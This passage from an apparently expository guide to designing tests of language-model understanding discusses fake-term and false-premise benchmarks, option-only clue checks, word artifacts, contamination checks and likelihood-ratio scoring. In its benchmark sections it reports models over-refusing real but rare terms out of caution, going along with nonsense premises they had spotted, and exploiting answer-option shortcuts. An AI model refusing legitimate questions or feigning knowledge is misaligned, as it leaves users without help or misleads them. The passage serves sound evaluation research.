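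The two scores seem to measure different things. Paulhus and Harms found that accuracy correlated at 0.46 with a short IQ test, and more strongly with its verbal questions than with the others. Bias was associated with narcissism instead. Paulhus and colleagues found bias even in anonymous answers. They think that habitual over-claimers believe what they say, which would make their claims bluffs in the sense used here, but not lies.

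### Making fakes by the thousand

Familiarity ratings are easy to score, but people usually ask language models for explanations. In *HypoTermQA* (2024), Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel had GPT-3.5 invent 1,000 terms and write questions that linked each usable invented term to a real one. One example pairs Platypus, a real language model, with "Wolf", which did not exist at the time. They also wrote control questions in which both terms were real.

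GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, both now very old, gave acceptable answers to only 5.7% and 5.6% of the questions with a fake. They scored 70% and 62% on the controls, so they were not simply bad at answering questions of this kind. The AI graders were wrong about 6% of the time, so the exact scores on the fakes mean little, but clearly the models hardly ever objected to them.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a newer and larger attempt, with more than 60,000 fake terms and names, none invented by a language model. To make a technical term, a program joins pieces of real words, preserving common prefixes and suffixes, and replaces a word in a real term with the result. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changes "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, book or place, the program combines a common pattern with a rarer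 phrase from the same category, producing names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference.

The program then searches for each result in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and papers, and discards anything that appears there. It tries four styles of capitalisation, so it discards "Nuclear Chemistry" even if the collection has it only in lower case. Two people rated a sample of the remaining results and found the fake technical terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but the fake names vaguer than real names.

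Jung and Gonen then ask about each fake in several ways. "What does it mean?" and "Where was it discovered?" presuppose that the term exists, while "Does the term exist?" does not. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the 21 models treated a sample of the fake technical terms as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
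| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |

A model's answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted hardly any of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained about a third of them when asked what they meant. It must often have explained terms that it was able to doubt. A tester who asks only whether terms exist, or only for dates, would miss this.

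The reasoning models did worse than most of the others, but they also differ from them in many other ways. In the table's only direct comparison, though, GPT-OSS did better with more reasoning. That comparison is imperfect too, because Jung and Gonen could count only finished answers, and the model often reached its length limit at the higher reasoning setting.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, accuracy mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version treated more fakes as real than the 14-billion one did for every type of question. The study tested none of the strongest models now available, so its percentages are weak evidence of how those models would perform.

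Jung and Gonen also asked about real terms and found that the models best at declining fake terms tended to decline more real ones too, so some of these models' success was just caution. The control is imperfect, though, because some of the questions are odd even when the subject is real. For example, a model may be right not to name a place when asked "Where did nuclear chemistry take place?"

A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had declined, and 11 of them contained a false statement about something related. A marker who stops reading at "I'm not aware of this term" will miss these errors.

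### Nonsense made of real words

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, uses false premises instead of fake terms, though some questions also include an invented concept. The current version has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev uses 13 techniques to write them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a mechanism where it doesn't belong.

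Three AI judges sort each answer into one of three categories, which Gostev defines on GitHub (as petergpt, in *BullshitBench v2*). An answer is "clear pushback" if the model plainly rejects the premise, "partial challenge" if it raises a problem but still works with the premise, and "accepted nonsense" if it treats the question as valid. The table gives the percentage of answers that were clear pushback. The GPT-5.5 chat figure comes from Gostev's May 2026 update, and the others come from the site of Arena, a company that compares AI models.

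| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 78 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 |

These models were fairly recent in the first half of 2026, except for GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, but all three leading companies have since released stronger ones. The single percentage also doesn't show the different ways a model responded. GPT-5.5 chat accepted the nonsense in only 27 cases. In 39 cases, the largest group, it raised a problem but carried on anyway.

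Whether a model fails by answering after it has spotted a fake term depends on what the test is for. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique that shares the benchmark's name, describes a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was "not a standard legal term", then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave it zero. Their instructions require that score when a model reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and answers without challenging it. Gemini did spot the fake term, but a company secretary who read the answer might well use the scoring system.

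Ashita Orbis argues that the benchmark therefore does not distinguish between detecting nonsense and refusing to engage with it. This is right in principle, but the effect seems small. A keyword search found explicit signs of detection in only 194 of the 3,242 answers that the judges had marked as accepting the nonsense. Moving all 194 to "partial challenge" would raise DeepSeek's average by 0.055 and Anthropic's by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the gap between them is more than 0.9. A wider search matched about a quarter of the failures, but most of the extra matches came from words such as "metaphor". These words were more common in failures than in successes, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected the nonsense.

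Arena reports that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help models reject nonsense, and suggests that reasoning training teaches them to solve whatever they are given. By Ashita Orbis's count, extra reasoning helped in 8 of 25 comparisons, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. The critique attributes much of the harm to longer answers, in which the objection no longer dominates. This may happen, but a model that has accepted the premise will also have more to write, so the length could instead be a result of the failure.

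One pair of answers suggests that reasoning sometimes does real harm. Asked about a made-up legal "elasticity" with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3 Pro said that no such thing existed. With reasoning on, it called the question "magnificent" and answered it using theories from psychology. The second answer would leave a reader believing that the elasticity exists, though Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in it.

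The judges are another possible source of error, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both a judge and the top scorer. But it rated Anthropic's models slightly more harshly than the other two judges did, while GPT-5.2 rated OpenAI's models noticeably more favorably.

A bigger weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a program that always replied "This question makes no sense" would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is obviously not such a program, but the benchmark can't measure how often it rejects an unusual question that does make sense. Law and finance have plenty of real terms that sound fake. A "dead cat bounce" is a brief rise in the price of a falling share, and the "fertile octogenarian" is a well-known problem in property law. If a tester mixed in questions about terms like these, a model would lose marks for excessive suspicion, and the tester could calculate d′.

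### When the fake turns out to mean something

Terms that question writers invent often turn out to exist already. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel searched the web for their 1,000 hypothetical terms and dropped the 210 that had results. A search can also miss a term that exists only in a book or another language, and an invented term can become real after the search. The Dolma corpus stops in 2023, so a search of it would miss newer terms, and any developer could name a language model Wolf tomorrow.

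An exact search has a more basic limitation, because it checks whether anyone has written a phrase, not whether it means anything. One of PhantomBench's fakes is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor would probably take the phrase to mean dermatitis caused by levamisole. Jung and Gonen count any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination, so a model that gives this explanation has hallucinated under their rule unless it makes clear that it is guessing from the parts of the phrase. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" is a much better fake, because urodynamics concerns the bladder and the carotid arteries are in the neck.

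Questionnaires for people can have the same flaw. *Detailed Methods for Study 2* describes a test in which the real item "Cloud Computing" appears with the foil "Randomized Digital Arrays". The designers searched Google to check that the foil was bogus. But arrays are a common way to store data, and programmers often put their elements in random order. Someone who knows this might reasonably claim slight familiarity with the foil, while someone who knows nothing about programming would correctly claim none.

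Before using a fake term, a writer should ask a specialist to try to give it a sensible meaning, and drop it if the specialist succeeds. Graders should also accept an answer such as "I haven't met this term, but it might mean dermatitis caused by levamisole". A good doctor would say this, and it doesn't mislead anyone.

Fake terms also become less useful over time. Once a benchmark is public, a chatbot's web search may find the benchmark itself, with the term listed as fake, and later models may learn the list in training. Generating fake terms by program helps because they can then be replaced automatically, as in PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often decline to answer because the search finds nothing, so testers should report whether search was on.

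### What a correct refusal shows

To reject a fake term, a test-taker must have some sense that it isn't real and be willing to say so. That willingness can change without any new knowledge. In the 2003 study, people claimed less knowledge when they were warned that some items didn't exist. When users complained that GPT-3 gave realistic answers to nonsense, one suggested instructing it to answer "yo be real" to any nonsense question. Willison quotes this instruction in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. Such an instruction can't teach a model anything about the subject of the questions.

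Training can probably have the same effect on a larger scale. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of the nonsense questions in BullshitBench, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91%. Arena concludes that models can be trained to reject nonsense, since neither size nor reasoning explains the difference between companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what caused the increase, but its models are unlikely to have come to understand law, medicine and physics twice as well between these versions.

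PhantomBench gives more direct evidence that knowing a subject does not always help a model reject fake terms from it. SaulLM 7B, which had extra training on legal texts, accepted 90% of the fake legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. In medicine, one specialised model did much better than its general counterpart and another did worse. Across models and questions, refusals of fake terms correlated more strongly with refusals of rare real terms (0.76) than with refusals of common ones (0.32). Jung and Gonen take this to mean that fake terms can stand in for rare ones in testing. The correlation also means that a model may decline a fake term because it is unfamiliar, without recognising that it is fake.

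Even a perfect d′ would not show that someone understands the terms. A person who memorised the headings in a law dictionary without reading any entries could claim to know every real term and reject every fake one. To test understanding, the tester has to ask what the real terms mean or how to apply them.

A false premise can test understanding directly if it conflicts with the concept and not just with a list of known terms. *XYBench* makes a related complaint that most tests in this field concern false facts, while people who ask for help are often wrong about method (*XYBench*, 2026). In the game from the section on load-bearing terms, row T pays 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, M pays 1 and 2, and B pays 0 and 2. The question "Which row strictly dominates T?" has a false premise, because M only ties with T in the first column and B does worse there. If the question says "weakly"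 instead, the answer is M.

Every term in both versions is real, so memorising a list of headings doesn't help. The writer can add a third version in which M yields 2 in both columns. M then strictly dominates T, so someone who has learned to object to every question will get this one wrong.

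## Checking a question for clues and prior exposure

A question can follow all of this advice and still contain a clue its writer hasn't noticed. The writer can look for one with a *partial-input test*, which means removing the part a test-taker should need and seeing whether anyone can still answer. Elazar and colleagues ran one by deleting the trophy and the suitcase from a Winograd schema.

### Running the test

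The part to remove depends on the question. In a multiple-choice test, the writer usually hides the question and shows only the options. In a reading test, the writer hides the passage. To check a word that the answer should depend on, the writer replaces it with a blank, as in "Which row ___ dominates T?" Most people would probably still answer M, which is correct if the missing word is "weakly". So only the version with "strictly" can reveal that someone skipped the word.

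Instructions for checking whether a model can answer a question without its passage should require the model to answer. Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, made a reading test of 10,000 three-option questions and first asked a model whether it had enough information to answer without the passage. The model said it didn't, but its answers still beat chance. Bradley then made two models answer every question without the passage and kept only the 1,027 that both got wrong.

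One attempt per question tells the writer little, because someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows a model the options eight times, in random orders, and rejects the question if the model picks the right one at least five times. The probability of doing this by guessing is

P(5 or more out of 8) = Σ C(8, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.027, summing over k = 5, 6, 7, 8.

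The check would therefore reject about 27 of every 1,000 questions that contain no clue at all, which most writers can afford.

The order of the options has to change because many models favour a particular position. When Ovcharov showed Llama 3.1 8B the options in their published order, it picked the first one 92% of the time. On a test where the first option is often correct, such a model seems to find clues even if it ignores the content of the options.

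The writer rewrites or drops each question that fails, then runs the check again on the rewritten ones, since a repair can add a new clue.

### How much the options give away

Many well-known tests do badly on this check. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each test and scored it on another. The figures are percentages.

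| Test | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the image nor the question. Models that are simply prompted with the options score lower on GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, than on the original, but the trained model found clues that the correction had missed.

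These figures show that right and wrong options differ in ways a program can learn, not that an ordinary model exploits the differences. Qwen3-4B got 41% on MMLU-Pro with training and 23% without it. On HellaSwag, Chandak and colleagues cite an earlier result of up to 70% from prompting alone. The MMMU-Pro figure may also be too high, because they combined the test's standard version with one that puts the question inside a picture. If the same options appeared in both versions and a random split put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, the model had seen some of the test options in training.

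Ovcharov tested the effect of dropping bad questions from a set of 11,990 that Ukraine publishes for aspiring appeal judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% right from the options alone. It got 1,419 of the questions right all eight times, while guessing would produce fewer than one. After Ovcharov dropped every question that failed the check, Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 that remained.

Other models then tried to answer the remaining questions without seeing them. The second column of figures gives the percentage each model would have got right just by favouring some answer positions over others.

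| Model | Options only | From position alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 24.7 |

Answer position explains nearly all of Llama's score, even though the model seems to beat chance. GPT-5.6 does use what the options say. Ovcharov confirmed this on 400 questions by putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy for each position is the share of the time it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's added up to 201%.

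Filtering with one model doesn't protect a test against a stronger one. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. Filtering also lowers the scores of the models used for it, because it keeps the questions they guessed wrong. That is why Haiku scored below 25%, and Bradley found the same effect with his two models. It's best to filter with models that the tester doesn't plan to compare.

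The wording of the options may have given GPT-5.6 a clue. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code will recognise the first phrase and notice that the second isn't legal language. That takes legal knowledge, but it doesn't require applying that knowledge to a child of a particular age.

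Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers from other questions. Sonnet's score from the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Ovcharov calls the result useless because a test-taker could exploit a score below chance by doing the opposite. But with four options, someone who rules out Sonnet's choice and guesses among the other three would be right (100 − 16.8) / 3 = 27.7% of the time, only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. The method seems more useful than Ovcharov claims, although he tried it on only 197 questions and with one model.

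Another set of law questions, LEXam, had no such clues. Its options all look like "i and iii", where the numerals refer to statements in the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both got 22.8% without seeing the question. This format only works for questions that contain a list of statements.

### The soda can

A high score from the options alone doesn't always mean the question is bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a trick and pick the soda can because soda is the only drink on the list. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly. This second method requires much of the knowledge that the question is meant to test.

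*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) argues that models often reason from the answer options when they can't see the question. The researchers gave 12 models only the options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test. They then read 180 explanations written by three of the models. Some relied on shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but many recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed a question and picked the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option.

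The contrast between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that has picked motor oil will suggest a question whose answer is motor oil, so its question can hardly match the real one. The 83% is impressive by itself, but we can't tell whether the model guessed the question first or picked the soda can for a bad reason and then thought of a question to fit. The explanations passed some standard checks for consistency with the models' answers, but those checks don't show whether the question or the answer came first. The models may also have seen some of the questions before.

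BenchMarker distinguishes clues in the options from prior exposure by having models guess the missing question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only the options, pick an answer and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. Its judgments matched human labels 82% of the time. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models get the answer right and the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker classed only 6% as having shortcuts.

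That 6% is probably too low, because a model would pass if it picked the soda can as the only drink and worked out afterwards that the question was about recycling. Reconstructing the question from the options also matters more for some questions than for others. Guessing the topic does little harm if the question tests whether someone can tell what is recyclable, but if the answer depends on one word in the question, nobody should be able to work out that word from the options.

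The writer could start to repair the soda can question by making the options more alike. Suppose the question is which item a household can recycle, and the options are a soda can, a Styrofoam cup, a broken china mug and a plastic straw. People drink from all of them, so the soda can is no longer the only drink. But it is now the only metal object, and a test-taker could still guess that the question is about recycling.

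Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's own repair has a similar weakness. In a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) belonged in a kitchen. They replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model picked the glass bottle instead. The model still chooses the odd one out, but it no longer earns a mark because that option is now wrong.

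A better fix is to choose options that would each be correct in some version of the question. For example, the options could be an aluminium soda can, a steel soup tin, a glass jar and a plastic bottle, and the question could describe a recycling plant that accepts only one kind of material.

| The plant accepts only | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| metal that a magnet picks up | steel soup tin |
| metal that a magnet doesn't pick up | aluminium soda can |
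| things made mostly from sand | glass jar |
| things made mostly from oil | plastic bottle |

Someone who sees only the options will average 25% across the four versions, whatever method they use. Guessing that the question is about recycling doesn't help them, because they would also have to guess the rule. The question now tests knowledge of materials and no longer depends on recycling rules that differ from town to town.

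Leaving such repairs to a model is risky. MMLU-Pro used a model to add wrong options to MMLU questions. For a question about how an atomic number changes, where the correct answer is "zero", the model added "does not change" as a wrong option, though it means the same thing. When Balepur and Rajasekaran's team asked three models to fix badly written TruthfulQA questions, the models introduced a new error in 56% to 68% of them.

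### Words that predict the answer

Clues can also lie in the wording of the question, and in a large test a program can find some of them by counting. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a very strict standard. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should predict the answer by itself. For a task with two possible answers, this means

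p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where y is the answer and xᵢ is, for example, the presence of a particular word. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. A feature that departs from it by a statistically detectable amount is an *artifact*.

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It really does appear more often in positive reviews, but anyone who understands English knows that "It's amazing that anyone paid to see this" isn't praise. A program that looks only for "amazing" will get many reviews right without understanding them. The word is therefore an artifact in a test of understanding, though it would be a good feature in a program for sorting reviews.

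To test a word, the tester finds the n questions that contain it and calculates p̂, the share of them that have a given answer. With p₀ as the share expected if the word had no effect,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Suppose "amazing" appears in 100 reviews and 80 are positive. Then z = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 6. A tester who checks thousands of words will find some high z values by chance, so Gardner and Merrill's team use a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of words. With an error rate of 1% and 28,000 words, z has to be at least about 5 to call a word an artifact, so "amazing" qualifies. If it appeared in only 20 reviews and 16 were positive, z would be 2.7, which is too low.

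The test flags smaller imbalances as a set grows. A word that appears 100 times is an artifact if about 75% of its questions share an answer, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, 52.5% is enough. Collecting more questions from the same writers won't remove a slight habit in their writing, but will make it easier to detect. In SNLI, a large set in which the test-taker says whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, even "for" and "to" are artifacts. These small correlations can affect models. When Gardner and colleagues showed single words on their own to a model trained on SNLI, the probability it gave the associated answer was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongest artifacts than for the weakest.

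A single-word correlation is not always a flaw, and the paper acknowledges that its choice of "simple" features is somewhat arbitrary. The counting method is also of little use on a test of 100 questions, where few words appear often enough, so hiding part of the question works better for small tests. Counting words would also miss the soda can, because the clue is that it is the only drink on the list.

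The paper also explains when editing questions removes artifacts. Under strong assumptions, editors should reverse the answer about half the time, regardless of which words they change. The editors of the BoolQ contrast set came close to this rate, and almost none of the words in their edited questions were artifacts. The editors of the IMDb film reviews reversed the answer every time, and their edited reviews were no better than the originals. If "amazing" appeared mostly in positive reviews before editing, the edited reviews that still contain it are mostly negative. Scoring the original and edited reviews together, as minimal pairs, avoids this problem.

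### Asking for a short answer

The writer can also remove the options and ask for a short answer, which then has to be graded. In *answer matching*, a model compares the short answer with a reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They used Scott's π to measure agreement with the program's marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer and 0.98 when it had one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference answer. Multiple-choice marking scored only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the test-taker had picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without the options. In other subjects, where humans marked the answers, recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the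 graders agreed with each other.

Scores can be much lower when a model writes its own answer instead of picking an option, and they also depend on the grader. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had two models grade the same free answers to questions about videos, using the correct option as the reference. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 63.2% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers, and GPT-5.4 mini accepted 54.0%. On another, Claude was the stricter grader, accepting 22.6% while GPT-5.4 mini accepted 30.2%, although Gemini had picked the right option 80.6% of the time.

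Grading errors matter most when few answers are right. If a is the true share of correct answers, m the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the measured score is

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a true score of 60% becomes 61%, but a true score of 10% becomes 18.5%. A tester should have people mark a sample of answers to estimate these error rates, and should allow only one short answer to each question. Otherwise a test-taker can give several answers, or a vague one, and hope the grader accepts it. Chandak and colleagues didn't test how well their graders resist this.

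Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of these can a household recycle?" has thousands of correct answers without the list. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer that the wording makes clear, which removed more than half of their questions.

As a compromise, Piercy and colleagues had AI agents search a video and showed them the options only when they had to answer. On six tests, this lowered the scores of three agents by at most 3.4 percentage points compared with showing the options from the start, so the options hardly guided the search. But the agents could still eliminate wrong options at the end, so this doesn't remove the problem with the soda can.

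Another compromise makes elimination harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list, and the test-taker answers each question from that list. An option that is obviously wrong for one question may be right for another. Eltahir and colleagues first dropped questions that two of three models could answer without the passage. On reading questions from the QuALITY test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and that of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list by itself doesn't explain the drop, because every model did at least as well as on the original test when the list was filled with answers to unrelated questions instead.

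### Has the test-taker seen the question before?

None of these checks can rule out contamination. A model that has memorised a perfectly written question will answer it correctly, and the partial-input test will detect this only if the model recognises the question from the part it is shown.

If a company publishes its training data, the tester can search it for the question. But *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased questions in the data raise scores, and a search for matching wording misses them. Most companies don't publish their data, so BenchMarker searches the web instead and has GPT-5 judge whether the results contain the question. It flagged 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA. In a trial, 86% of its flags were correct, but it missed many questions that people could find. A question can also be online without a model having memorised it.

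Another check is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to restore it. A model can work out a correct answer from knowledge of the subject, but it can't easily work out a wrong option that someone made up. Ovcharov tried this with the Ukrainian questions, using only hidden options of at least 20 characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 8.6% of them almost word for word and GPT-5.4 restored 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the questions. But when given the options alone, they did no better on the questions whose hidden option they could restore than on the others, so memory of the test doesn't seem to explain their high scores in that condition.

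Some hidden options are easy to guess. If the other three are 10, 20 and 30, almost anyone would suggest 40. The tester should therefore run the same check on newly written questions, which no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models restored far fewer hidden options than on older tests, but still got a few right.

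Without such a control, results can be very misleading. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that 72.5% of its MMLU questions showed signs of memorisation. It counted a question as showing signs if a model restored at least half the words of a hidden option, or a single word missing from the question. But a single missing word is often easy to guess. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a model restored 43% to 70% of missing words when the same word could appear in the sentence next to the gap. The share of options that models restored exactly, 14.2% on average, is better evidence of memorisation.

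In the MMLU study, DeepSeek-R1 filled none of the 513 gaps, while the other models filled at least half. It also answered only 29% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly, barely better than guessing. A strong model can usually fill in a missing word, so the researchers' program probably failed to read its answers. If so, we can't infer anything about memorisation or understanding from its steady accuracy on reworded questions.

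A third check gives the model the start of a question and asks it to continue. Fascendini and colleagues did this with the first 40% of each riddle. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested the method with seven models on 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than every model. The models completed no problems exactly after seeing 40% or 60% of the text, but completed 8.6% exactly after seeing 80%, because many of these problems end with a stock phrase such as "Find m+n". A tester should leave at least 15 words to complete, as Anand recommends, and compare the model's continuation with those of models from other companies. If they all complete the sentence, it was probably predictable.

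This check can miss leaks too. According to Anand, an earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in a mathematics test. A model that DeepSeek made by training it further completed only 2.6%. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the problems but kept some of the benefit of having seen them, although Anand stresses that this isn't proven. Passing a contamination check is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test.

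### What people can check

People still need to check whether the official answer is right. When Piercy and colleagues reviewed LVBench, a popular test about long videos, they corrected 20.5% of the answers. At least two experts should answer each question separately, without seeing the official answer. The question is probably unclear if they disagree with each other, and the official answer is probably wrong if they agree on a different one.

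Skilled people from other fields should then try the question, with plenty of time and web access, and they should fail. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has "Google-proof" in its full name for this reason. If a historian can answer a chemistry question after half an hour of searching, the question either contains a clue or doesn't require much understanding of chemistry.

A few non-experts can't establish whether a single multiple-choice question can be answered without expertise. If three people guess among four options, at least one of them will be right 58% of the time, so a writer who drops every question that any of them gets right will lose more than half of the good questions. Dropping a question only when at least two are right loses about 16%. It also helps to check the non-experts' average score on the whole test, which should be close to 25%.

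Some of the non-experts should see only the options. Ovcharov didn't test people, so we don't know whether a Ukrainian lawyer could also answer half of the judges' questions from the options alone. If lawyers can, the problem is how the examiners write options, rather than anything specific to language models.

Non-experts may fail a question because they don't know a term, such as "consideration" in the question about Tom's car, so their failure doesn't prove that the question tests understanding. To check, the writer can give half of the non-experts a glossary. If that half does as well as the experts, the question was testing vocabulary.

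## Scoring pairs and families of questions together

Someone who guesses between two options will get even a carefully checked question right half the time, so one right answer is weak evidence of understanding. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the test-taker understands) / P(result, if the test-taker is bluffing)

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely with or without understanding, so the examiner learns nothing from it. A ratio above 1 is evidence of understanding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

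Suppose someone who understands a two-option item gets it right 95% of the time, allowing for slips, while a bluffer guesses. A right answer is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely from the person who understands as from the bluffer. For getting both halves of a minimal pair right, the ratio is 0.95² / 0.5² = 3.61, and for passing ten pairs it is 3.61¹⁰, or about 376,000. Multiplying assumes that the answers are *independent*, meaning that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the next right.

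The probability that someone understands also depends on how common understanding is among test-takers. If only one test-taker in 100 understands the topic, the odds start at 1 to 99. One passed pair raises them to 3.61 to 99, a probability of 3.5%. Five passed pairs raise the probability to 86%, and after ten the odds are about 3,800 to 1 in favour of understanding.

A failed pair has a ratio of (1 − 0.9025) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.13. Someone who passes eight pairs and fails two has a combined ratio of 3.61⁸ × 0.13², or about 490, so the evidence is still strong despite the two failures.

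### What pairing adds

Twenty right answers to unrelated questions would give the same ratio of 1.9²⁰, or 376,000. Pairing therefore gains nothing against someone who guesses at random. It even loses a little information, because a pair with one mistake gets the same mark as a pair with two.

Pairing helps against a bluffer with a fixed habit, such as answering yes to every question about Ben and the well.

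| Test-taker | Items right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understands, but slips 5% of the time | 95 | 90 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 25 |
| Gives the same answer to both halves | 50 | 0 |

An examiner who marks each item separately can't tell the last two apart. Marking the Winograd schemas this way gave RoBERTa half credit whenever it gave the same answer to both questions in a pair. A pair score well below 25% also suggests that the test-taker is answering from habit and isn't just guessing.

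### How many slips to allow

The pass mark matters more with larger families of questions. Suppose a test-taker gives 16 answers to a family of two-option questions. The table compares three rules, again assuming that someone who understands is right 95% of the time and a bluffer 50%.

| Rule for passing | Passes with understanding | Passes by guessing | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
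| All 16 right | 44% | 0.0015% | 28,800 | 0.56 |
| At least 15 right | 81% | 0.026% | 3,100 | 0.19 |
| At least 14 right | 96% | 0.21% | 460 | 0.04 |

Under the strictest rule, a pass is overwhelming evidence against guessing, but a fail means very little, because more than half of the people who understand will also fail. Allowing two mistakes still makes a lucky pass very unlikely, and it makes a fail strong evidence that something is wrong. To find out who understands, an examiner should therefore usually allow a mistake or two. Requiring a perfect score makes sense when the aim is to test whether someone can do a job without mistakes.

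### Bluffers who do better than guessing

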